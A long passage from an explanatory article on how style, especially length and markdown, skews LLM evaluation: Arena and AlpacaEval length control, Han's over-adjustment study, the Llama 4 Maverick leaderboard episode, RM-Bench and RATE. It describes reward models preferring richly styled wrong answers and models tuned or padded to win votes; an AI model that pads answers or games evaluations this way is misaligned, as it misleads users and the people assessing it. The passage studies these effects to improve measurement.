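Votes against other opponents can also help, but adding opponents is not enough. If every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the regression could still count the effect of each model's length as part of its strength. Arena's relative difference does not allow this exactly. For models that always wrote 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the relative difference would be 0.33 between the first and second and 0.33 between the second and third, but 0.60 between the first and third, instead of the sum, 0.67. But an estimate that relied on that small discrepancy would depend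 more on the formula than on how people voted.

Using one length coefficient for all models, as Arena does, helps much more. The regression can estimate the effect of length from pairs of models whose relative answer lengths vary a lot, then apply that estimate to X and Y, whose relative answer lengths never vary. This works only if voters reward extra length in X's answers as much as they do in other models' answers.

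### The positivity condition

The table depends on a kind of variation that causal inference calls positivity, which means that every kind of case has some chance of taking each value of the variable being compared. For style control, a model must sometimes write answers about as long as its opponents' on every kind of prompt that matters. If X matches Y's length only on simple factual questions, the votes contain no direct evidence about how X's essays would do if they were as short as Y's.

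AlpacaEval is more exposed to this problem than Arena because it estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. In an appendix to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object that AlpacaEval reports length-controlled win rates without checking whether positivity holds. They argue that when a model's answers are consistently longer than the baseline's, it is impossible to estimate accurately how good those answers would be at the baseline's length.

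Two features of AlpacaEval's regression make the problem worse. First, the tanh function flattens large differences. If a model's answers are always between three and five standard deviations longer, the length feature only ranges from 0.995 to 0.9999, which makes it practically a constant, like the model term. Second, the regression penalises large length coefficients, which Dubois and colleagues added to weaken the truncation attack. When the two terms are nearly interchangeable, this penalty shifts credit from length to the model's strength. A model that gives long answers to every prompt will therefore keep much of what it gained from length.

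D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that this had happened to one of their models. They had trained versions of Llama 3 8B on several sets of data and tested them on AlpacaEval and on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. The model they suspected had learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and its answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters, nearly the length of an average baseline answer (2,049 characters). The other model in the table, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's minimal corrections of Llama's answers, made the largest gains on MixEval-Hard.

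| Model | Added characters | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MixEval-Hard, June questions | MixEval-Hard, August questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated GPT-4 Turbo | 1,883 | +7.0 | +2.5 | +5.1 |
| Learned from corrections | 520 | +5.1 | +7.7 | +6.0 |

The more verbose model came out ahead on AlpacaEval but was far behind on the June questions. The two models were nearly level on the August questions, so the evidence that its AlpacaEval score was inflated is weaker than it would be from the June results alone. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offered the violation of positivity only as a possible explanation. Their objection to the method doesn't depend on this example, because the regression returns a number whether or not there are any comparisons at similar length.

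When a model's answers don't vary enough, they suggest prompting it for shorter or longer ones. This creates the missing comparisons instead of extrapolating to them.

### An adjustment that reversed an effect

A Korean experiment shows how different the results of these two approaches can be. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to answer in a short, plain style. Before training, 97% of its answers contained bullets and the median answer was almost 1,500 characters long. After training, fewer than 1% contained bullets and the median was 152 characters.

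Han then asked both versions about investments and counted how often they gave the warnings that Korean industry rules require, such as that investors can lose their principal. The style training never mentioned these warnings, but the retrained model gave them much less often. A strict automatic detector found 27.6% of the required warnings in the original model's answers and 6.1% in the retrained model's. A broader detector found 36.4% and 14.0%. The drop was about 22 percentage points with either detector.

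The obvious explanation for why the retrained model gave warnings less often is that its answers were shorter and left less room for them. Han first tested this by adding the logarithm of each answer's length to a regression, much as Arena adjusts for style. The estimated effect of the training changed sign, so the retrained model appeared more likely than the original to give warnings in answers of the same length. Han rejected this result as over-adjusted.

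Over-adjustment means controlling for something that the cause changed, in a way that removes or distorts part of the effect. Here the training had changed the length, and controlling for length can quite easily reverse the sign of the training's estimated effect. On the strict detector's figures, the retrained model's log-odds of giving a warning were 1.77 lower than the original's, and its answers were about a tenth as long. If the regression estimates that a tenfold cut in length lowers the log-odds by more than 1.77, it predicts that the original model would give warnings less often than the retrained one at that length, so the estimated effect of training becomes positive. Hardly any of the original model's answers were that short, so the prediction is mostly extrapolation.

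Han then assigned the lengths by instructing each version to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, using a larger set of 192 prompts. The table gives the retrained model's rate of warnings minus the original's, in percentage points.

| Requested length | Broader detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| No request (original 48 prompts) | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
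| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |

A small gap remained at 400 and 800 characters, but it was indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. None of these results supports the conclusion drawn from the regression, that the training had made warnings more likely at equal length.

Neither version hit the length targets exactly. When asked for 800 characters, the original model wrote a median of 1,062. Han still compared answers by requested length rather than actual length. Grouping them by actual length would have brought back the original problem, because short answers may differ from long ones in other ways.

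Another part of the study shows how misleading such sorting can be. Han gave the models 8,139 questions about social groups that the accompanying text did not contain enough information to answer, so the right response was to say so. Further safety training cut the number of stereotyped answers from 1,397 to 535. Yet among the questions each version answered, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 86% to 93%. After the training, the model declined most of the questions it used to answer, and nearly all the remaining stereotyped answers had been there before. Someone who compared only answered questions would have concluded that the training made the model more prejudiced. Comparing only answers of equal length carries a similar risk, because each model's habits determine which of its answers qualify.

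The length experiment is limited to one model, and it measures the wording of answers rather than anyone's preference between them. Nobody has checked the two detectors against human readings. Han acknowledges that the records of the investment tests can't prove which version of the model produced which answers. The results show that asking for brevity is enough to remove most of the warnings, but they don't prove that the training removed them this way.

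The retrained model warns investors about 22 points less often when people use it as it comes, and at most about 5 points less often when they request a particular length. Each figure is correct for its group of users, but the regression produced neither. An error this large is less likely in a model ranking, where lengths overlap more. Even the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gained so much from AlpacaEval's correction, wrote answers more than half as long as the baseline's on average. But the distinction between using a model as it comes and requesting a particular length applies to rankings too.

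### The case for adjusting

The main reason to adjust for length is that developers can change it with almost no effort. A one-sentence request for brevity or detail could swing GPT-4 Turbo's raw AlpacaEval win rate by about 40 points, without changing what the model knew. A score that depends so heavily on one instruction reflects both the model and its prompt, yet Dubois and colleagues point out that people read a benchmark score as a fact about the model.

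Rankings also influence how developers train their models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, the benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers get such data by entering models in Arena, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data Arena had collected. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. The experiment doesn't separate what the model learned about style from what it learned about the prompts, but it shows that a developer with access to the data can train for this kind of test very effectively, and if voters reward padding, some of that training will teach models to pad their answers.

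This argument is about incentives, so the adjustment doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. Suppose the true effect of length on votes were 30 points per standard deviation and the regression deducted 43. The adjusted ranking would be unfair to thorough models, but it would still stop developers from gaining by padding answers. However, the excess deduction would also let a model gain up to 13 points by leaving out material that voters value at less than that. The truncation attack on AlpacaEval was an extreme case of this.

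### The case for leaving style in

People who vote for a structured answer may have a good reason. A header helps them find the part they need, and a numbered list makes a procedure easier to follow. Someone choosing a chatbot will read its answers with the formatting it gives them. The raw ranking is therefore more relevant to them than the style-controlled one, which predicts preferences between equally formatted answers that they will seldom see.

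Readers also disagree about style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, analyzes Arena votes as an economist would analyze purchases and estimates how tastes vary with the type of prompt. In its estimates, perceived quality correlates strongly with benchmark performance and reasoning ability, while tastes differ mainly over readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. The models also differ systematically in these features. If so, style adjustment removes some real differences between products, like that between a short newspaper article and a long one. A single coefficient also represents an average reader, so it deducts too little for someone who dislikes long answers and too much for someone who wants them.

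Equal length is also an ambiguous standard, because a long answer can be shortened in many ways. An editor could cut the repetition from the three-hundred-word answer about Everest or cut its explanation of vapour pressure, and a voter would probably treat the two results very differently. Han encountered this problem when shortening training answers from a median of 1,076 characters to about 143 by keeping only their opening sentences. The cuts also reduced the share of answers that asked the user a clarifying question from 34% to 9%, and the share that expressed any reservation from 52% to 24%. A regression coefficient for length averages over whatever accompanied length in past votes, and only rewriting experiments let researchers specify which words to remove.

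How easily a reader can change the style also matters. If a model gives the same content in fewer words when asked to be brief, its usual length is a default, and discounting it seems fair. But if asking for brevity also removes the warnings, as in Han's investment questions, length and content are not separable for that model, and a ranking that separates them will mislead the people who rely on it.

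### Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025

The release of Meta's Llama 4 models in April 2025 gives some idea of how much of a model's style four counts can capture. Meta promoted the Arena result of Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Arena was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked 2nd without style control and 5th with it. Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

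Arena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

If the two versions had differed only in length and markdown, and the regression had measured both effects correctly, their style-controlled scores would have been about the same. Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, which left it 27 places above the released one. This comparison is inexact because the released version's 32nd place was probably on the main ranking, which had no style terms at the time. Style control may well have raised the released version, which was plainer, but to catch up it would have had to climb more than twice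 as far as Grok-2-mini fell in 2024. Places are also a poor measure of distance because many scores differed only marginally, as The Decoder notes.

The size of the coefficients helps explain why the experimental version fell so little. By the estimates Chen and colleagues published the same month, a model averaging one standard deviation ahead of its opponents on length, headers, lists and bold text would lose about 52 points, 41 of them for length. Anything else that made the experimental version appealing stayed in its score. The score dropped further when Chen and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression, probably mostly because of tone. Humour, flattery and a conversational manner may also matter, and a five-level tone label can record them only roughly.

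Some of the remaining gap may come from luck rather than style. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score will tend to pick one that was lucky. In its reply to their study, Arena estimated this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. With an 11-point advantage, a variant would win 52% of the time against an equally good model, so luck is unlikely to explain much of the difference between 5th and 32nd.

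Testing many variants also lets a developer find the one voters really like best, and more votes won't remove that advantage. Arena argued in its reply that any sizeable gain in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model. For Maverick, that depends on whether a manner that wins votes counts as an improvement. The experimental version may also have given more helpful answers, which would justify its large remaining lead over the released version after style control. The votes alone can't show how much of that lead came from style the regression missed and how much from better content.

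Arena added the released version to the leaderboard and said it would update its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. For people who wanted to know how the downloadable model would perform, this was more useful than controlling for more style features, and it didn't require anyone to decide which parts of the experimental version's appeal were legitimate.

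## Testing reward models on the same answers in three styles

Researchers can test a reward model on the same content in different styles, a comparison Arena's voters never saw for Llama 4 Maverick. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, with each answer produced in three styles. In earlier tests such as RewardBench, the better answer often came from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers.

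### A correct answer and a wrong one

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains, one of which has two parts.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factually accurate answer | The same answer with an error inserted |
| Mathematics | 529 | A solution that reaches the known result | A solution that does not |
| Code | 228 | A program that passes its tests | A program that fails them |
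| Safety: should answer | 157 | A helpful answer | A needless refusal |
| Safety: should refuse | 284 | A refusal | A harmful answer |

The chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, excluding those with no factual content. Liu, Yao and colleagues got GPT-4o to corrupt its own answers by giving it a long prompt with 23 examples of errors slipped into true statements. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was accurate and that the corrupted one contained the error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt and kept one right answer and one wrong one.

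Some safety prompts only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, GPT-4o wrote the wrong answer under instructions to be overcautious. For harmful requests, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the wrong answer. The difference between a refusal and instructions for a bank robbery is obvious, and the results reflect this.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with markdown, so its original answers served as the richest style. Liu, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the markdown without changing the content, which gave a detailed plain version. They then had it summarise that version to get a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones.

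### Nine comparisons and three scores

Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. The reward model passes a comparison if it gives the correct answer the higher reward.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed plain | Wrong: detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
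| **Correct: detailed markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style. Normal accuracy is the average of the cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Hard accuracy is the average of the cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style. For example, a comparison between one correct sentence about Everest and three hundred formatted words with the wrong temperature would belong in the top right cell.

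A little algebra shows what the three scores measure. Suppose a reward is the sum of a part for content and a part for style. Let q be the correct answer's lead on content, and b the bonus for the richer style. The correct answer's total lead is then

- q + b in an Easy comparison,
- q in a Normal comparison,
- q − b in a Hard comparison.

A reward model that ignores style has b = 0 and should get about the same accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard. A model that scores answers only on style would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard if it gave richer styles higher scores, and the reverse if it gave plainer styles higher scores. In both cases its overall average, the mean of the three, would be 50%, the same as guessing. The overall average is a poor measure of the effect of style because the accuracy a style bonus adds on Easy is mostly lost on Hard.

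Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The first answer, which scored 4.48, correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, in which something is in two states at once. The second, which scored 4.47, wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which concerns linked particles. The third repeats the error but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66.

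The right word raised the reward by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Differences in reward are log-odds, so this reward model gives the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer wrong one. RM-Bench records only which reward is higher, so it would count the first comparison as a full success, even though 50.2% is barely better than chance.

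### The results in 2024

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is worse than random guessing. They describe many reward models as closer to "style preference models" than to judges of substance.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
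| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety: should answer | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Safety: should refuse | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |

Each of the four domains has equal weight in the overall scores. Without safety, where style hardly mattered, the Hard average would be 31%. In chat, mathematics and code, this reward model chose the wrong answer more than two times out of three when that answer had the richer style. In code, it did little better than chance even when the styles matched, so there was little judgement of content for style to override.

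Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model from Nvidia, rates correctness and verbosity separately, but this did not solve the problem. Its correctness ratings clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the safety domain, but in mathematics and code the ratings for the two groups overlapped heavily.

The training data made a large difference. The table compares models trained from the same 13-billion-parameter base, each on 60,000 examples from one of four datasets. For each dataset, it includes an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number, and a chat model trained with DPO. A DPO model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

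| Training data | Ordinary: Easy / Normal / Hard | DPO: Easy / Normal / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (human choices) | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6 |
| StackExchange (forum upvotes) | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2 |
| Nectar (rankings by GPT-4) | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4 | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5 | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5 |

The ordinary reward model trained on Arena votes could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in the same style, but it strongly favoured the richer style. One would expect this if few voters notice small errors and many respond to length. The DPO models scored higher than the ordinary models on Normal for all four datasets, but their style preferences were less consistent. On HH-RLHF, the ordinary model favoured rich answers and the DPO model favoured plain ones, although both were trained on the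 same human choices.

### High Hard accuracy from a preference for plain answers

Hard accuracy alone can be a misleading way to rank reward models, even though most of them fail on Hard. By that measure, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, would have ranked far ahead of Skywork's model in 2024.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | +42.4 |
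| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | +56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |
| SteerLM-70B | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 52.5 | −6.0 |

SOLAR did worse when the correct answer had the richer style than when it had the plainer one, so its b is negative. This preference for plain answers helps in every Hard comparison, where the correct answer is the plainer one, and hurts in every Easy comparison. When both answers had the same style, SOLAR picked the correct one less often than Skywork's model did.

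Mathematics gives the clearest example. SOLAR's accuracy there was 52.3% on Normal, close to guessing, but 60.0% on Hard and 44.5% on Easy. The extra points on Hard came from a preference for short solutions. In chat, by contrast, SOLAR's Normal accuracy of 82.7% was the highest of any model tested, so its 80.3% on Hard reflects an ability to spot factual errors. In code it had the opposite preference, scoring 56.0% on Easy and 42.5% on Hard.

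A developer can also produce a high Hard score by accident. When Wang and colleagues reweighted a reward model's training data by length alone, Hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but Normal fell from 70.0% to 66.7% and Easy from 87.6% to 46.3%.

Reporting both Normal accuracy and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy avoids most of these mistakes. Normal accuracy measures how well a reward model recognises the correct answer when style gives little help either way. The gap shows which style the model prefers and how often that preference changes its verdict. Neither number is enough alone. SteerLM-70B had a gap of only six points, but its Normal accuracy of 54.9% was close to chance, and choosing at random would also produce a small gap. Average accuracy can hide these differences, as it did for BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR, which had nearly the same average despite almost opposite faults.

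The gap between Easy and Hard scores is best read one domain at a time, because averaging across domains can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. The ordinary reward model trained on Nectar, for example, had a modest overall gap of 16 points, but it scored 59 points higher on Easy than on Hard in chat and 32 points lower in mathematics.

### How much the content changes with the style

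The average lengths of the three versions of an answer suggest that their content differs, although the analysis above assumes it is the same. The table gives the number of tokens in the correct answers.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed plain | Detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

A 40-token chat answer can't contain everything in a 351-token one. The concise answer about Schrödinger's cat is a single sentence. The detailed plain version adds who devised the thought experiment and when, and the markdown version also describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison. A reward model that prefers the longer versions may be rewarding length or an explanation that many readers would want.

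The step from markdown to plain text should have been less likely to change the content, since GPT-4o was told to leave it alone. But in the safety domain, the average correct answer fell from 385 tokens to 172, which is too large a drop to explain by the removal of asterisks and hash signs. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how to get past a bank's security system. The markdown refusal ends with a list of suggestions, including two-factor authentication, and the plain text refusal omits most of the list.

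The two comparisons between detailed plain and detailed markdown answers therefore isolate markdown best, especially for code, where the markdown version is only about 6% longer, compared with 21% in chat, 44% in mathematics and 124% in safety. A reward model that ignores formatting should be equally accurate whether the markdown is on the correct answer or the wrong one, so the difference in accuracy between the two comparisons estimates its preference for markdown. Even in code, the two versions can differ in more than markdown. In the paper's example, the markdown version has comments inside the program that the plain version lacks.

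Easy and Hard accuracy each combine one of these cells with two cells that involve a concise answer. Readers therefore can't tell from the three published scores alone whether a reward model prefers markdown, length or fuller explanations. Developers who run the test have all nine cells and could publish them without further testing. Separating the attributes properly requires rewrites that change only one at a time.

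Rewriting can also change how visible the mistake is. One of the coding tasks asks for numbers halfway between two integers to be rounded away from zero. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds such numbers to the nearest even integer. The detailed versions of the wrong answer also falsely say that the function rounds them away from zero. The concise version omits this claim, so a reward model has one fewer clue to the mistake. The Normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched either, since the detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer than the correct ones.

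It also isn't always clear which answer a reward model should prefer. In chat, a Hard comparison can pair a correct 40-token answer with a 400-token answer that contains a single error, and RM-Bench counts a preference for the longer one as a failure. That standard is right for a program that doesn't run or a solution with the wrong result, but less clearly right for a long, mostly accurate answer to an open question. Wu and Aji's experts rated answers with several minor errors about as highly as correct ones half as long. RM-Bench gives no human scores for the Hard comparisons, so we don't know how often careful people would fail them.

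Length and markdown are also only part of style. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a preference their test does not cover. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favour or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. RM-Bench is of little use for measuring that preference, because GPT-4o wrote nearly all of its answers.

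### The link to trained language models

Reward models are useful mainly for training language models, so Liu, Yao and colleagues checked whether those with better RM-Bench scores produce better language models. They used the four ordinary reward models trained on HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Nectar and Arena votes. Each had been used to train a language model from the same base with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and the language models' results on mathematics, code and safety tests was 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench scores, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

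This is weak evidence. The p-values suggest that the correlations were calculated from twelve points, one for each of four reward models on each of three groups of tasks. Twelve independent points with a correlation of 0.55 would have a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. But the points aren't independent, because each reward model supplies three of them. With four independent points, a correlation would need to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

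The choice of score adds some doubt. The researchers used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers about code are nearly always in markdown. This is plausible, but being free to choose among three scores makes it easier to find a correlation.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also found that reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced language models whose scores on Arena-Hard-Auto depended less on style. This trend depends largely on one of the four reward models, which was trained on HH-RLHF and had a Hard accuracy of 52.8%. The other three had Hard accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2%. They acknowledge that the relationship may not hold for other base models or training methods.

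More recent work is a reason to be cautious about any fixed test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. A language model that learned from a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that same point in training, a language model that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. Another experiment in the paper illustrates that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed set of answers need not be the best one to train against. The language model keeps changing during training and can produce answers unlike any in the test.

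### Scores in 2026

The best scores are now far higher than those from 2024. The largest improvement came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained eight reward models on much better data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Fewer than 20 trained annotators verified a small part of them over about nine months, using search engines and language models to check facts. Language models then labelled more pairs using the human verdicts as examples, concentrating on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. The team filtered the rest automatically by checking the labels against reward models and LLM judges. This left 26 million pairs.

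The table compares some of these models with the strongest of the older conventional reward models in the same paper. The researchers also trained the "40M" version on discarded pairs whose labels they had reversed.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy − Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 | 35.5 |
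| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 4.1 |

Unlike SOLAR, these models improved on Hard without losing accuracy on Normal or Easy. More data alone would not have achieved this, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier version of the data brought no improvement over the small initial set. The base model also mattered, because the two 8-billion-parameter versions trained on the same 26 million pairs differ by 16 points on Hard.

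With so much public data, some test items could have leaked into the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. They then searched the full answers for shorter matches and found no real overlap. This makes copied test items unlikely, although a search for matching text can miss paraphrases.

The gap between Easy and Hard scores can shrink even if a reward model's style preference doesn't. Suppose that a richer style adds 1.1 to the log-odds that the model chooses an answer. If the model is right 75% of the time when styles match, it scores 90% on Easy and 50% on Hard, a gap of 40 points. If it is right 95% of the time, it scores 98% on Easy and 86% on Hard, a gap of 12. Those figures are close to the scores of Skywork's 2024 model and its V2 successor on Llama 3.1 8B. Between those two models, the gap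 fell from 42 points to 10, but in log-odds it fell only from about 2.2 to 1.6. The conversion is rough because it uses averages over domains, but it suggests that much of the progress came from recognising errors better. The remaining preference can still matter in training, where many of the answers that a reward model compares are equally correct.

Fein and colleagues tested three V2 models on padded answers and found a significant length bias in each. Several newer models in that test penalised padding, whereas the V2 models still do better on RM-Bench when the correct answer has the richer style. These results are compatible because the padding added words to a solution that was already complete, while RM-Bench's detailed answers often explain more than its concise ones.

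The V2 series still leads in later comparisons. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the Llama 3.1 8B version has the highest RM-Bench average at 92.8%, just ahead of a new method built on the larger Qwen3.5-27B, at 91.5%. Small differences between papers mean little, though, because the same model can get different scores. InternLM2-20B's Hard accuracy is 50.7% in the original paper and 62.8% in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' table. The set of prompts may have changed too. The original chat percentages are consistent with 183 prompts, the number given in the paper's text, but its table of statistics and later users count 129.

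Reward models trained on less data still depend heavily on style. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained several on about 40,000 pairs and changed how the models combine information from different parts of an answer into one score. On the smallest base model, Phi-3.5-mini, their method raised the RM-Bench average from 58.0% to 59.8%. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0% and Easy accuracy from 79.1% to 92.2%, but Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The new model was better at recognising correct answers but also much more inclined to prefer richly styled ones. Reporting only averages over the three levels, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) does, would hide such a change.

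People sometimes ask for a particular style, so a reward model with a perfect RM-Bench score could still handle style badly. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow differing preferences, using four style-controlled answers for each of 1,097 instances. The best of the 24 reward models tested reached a pairwise accuracy of 69.97%.

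## Rewriting answers to change one attribute at a time

RM-Bench's concise answers contain less explanation as well as fewer words, so a reward model that gives them lower scores may be responding to either difference. Researchers try to separate the two with counterfactual rewrites, which are versions of an answer that differ from the original in one attribute and, ideally, nothing else. To measure how much length affects a reward model's score, a researcher could have a language model expand the one-sentence answer about Everest to three sentences without adding a fact, score both versions with the reward model, and take the difference. Averaging this difference over many answers gives an estimate of the average treatment effect of length.

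Rewriting answers makes it possible to compare each one with another version of itself, which separates the effect of length from that of whatever tends to come with it, such as completeness or better spelling. It would be simpler to take an existing dataset and subtract the average reward of the short answers from that of the long ones, but the result includes the effects of those other qualities, as does a length coefficient estimated from votes.

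The method's main fault is that rewriters change other things too. When GPT-4o changes one attribute of a sloppy answer, it usually corrects the spelling as well. If the reward model penalizes misspellings, the correction raises the score, and the increase is wrongly attributed to the attribute being tested.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting every answer twice and comparing the two rewrites. They demonstrated this by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not matter. One review started with a vowel and was full of typos that the researchers had added, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two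 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Its estimate for a single answer depends on whether the original has the attribute:

- original without the attribute: effect = reward of first rewrite − reward of second rewrite
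- original with the attribute: effect = reward of second rewrite − reward of first rewrite

Whether or not the original answer has the attribute, RATE subtracts the score of the version without it from the score of the version with it. GPT-4o wrote both versions. RATE averages these differences over all the answers and never uses the original's score.

A little algebra shows why the errors cancel. Suppose a reward is the sum of a part c for content, a bonus t if the answer is long, and a part u for everything else the rewriter might alter, such as spelling and tone. For a short original, the three rewards are

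- original (short): c + u₀
- first rewrite (long): c + t + u₁
- second rewrite (short): c + u₂

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives t + u₁ − u₀, which overestimates t whenever the rewriter tidies up the text. Comparing the two rewrites gives t + u₁ − u₂. If GPT-4o tidies to the same extent in both directions, u₁ and u₂ are equal on average, so this difference averages t.

Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for laypeople, with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Four of the original answers count as short and four as long. The table gives the average rewards, multiplied by 1,000.

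| Original answers | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short ones | 108.9 | 138.0 (now long) | 133.9 (short again) |
| Four long ones | 123.0 | 114.5 (now short) | 114.4 (long again) |

These few numbers give three different estimates of the effect of length:

- The naive estimate compares the originals: 123.0 − 108.9 = 14.1.
- The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with its first rewrite. This gives 29.1 for the short answers and 8.5 for the long ones, an average of 18.8.
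- RATE compares the two rewrites, which gives 4.1 for the short answers and about zero for the long ones, an average of 2.0.

The short answers gained 25 points from being lengthened and shortened again. One of them was written casually, without capital letters, and GPT-4o had turned it into polished prose. The single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of that polish in the effect of length. Eight answers are too few to establish anything about ArmoRM, and the RATE figure of 2.0 is well within the margin of error around zero.

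Reber and colleagues also tested the method on larger samples where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, because its score should depend on whether a film review is positive and not on how long it is. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed a lot and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

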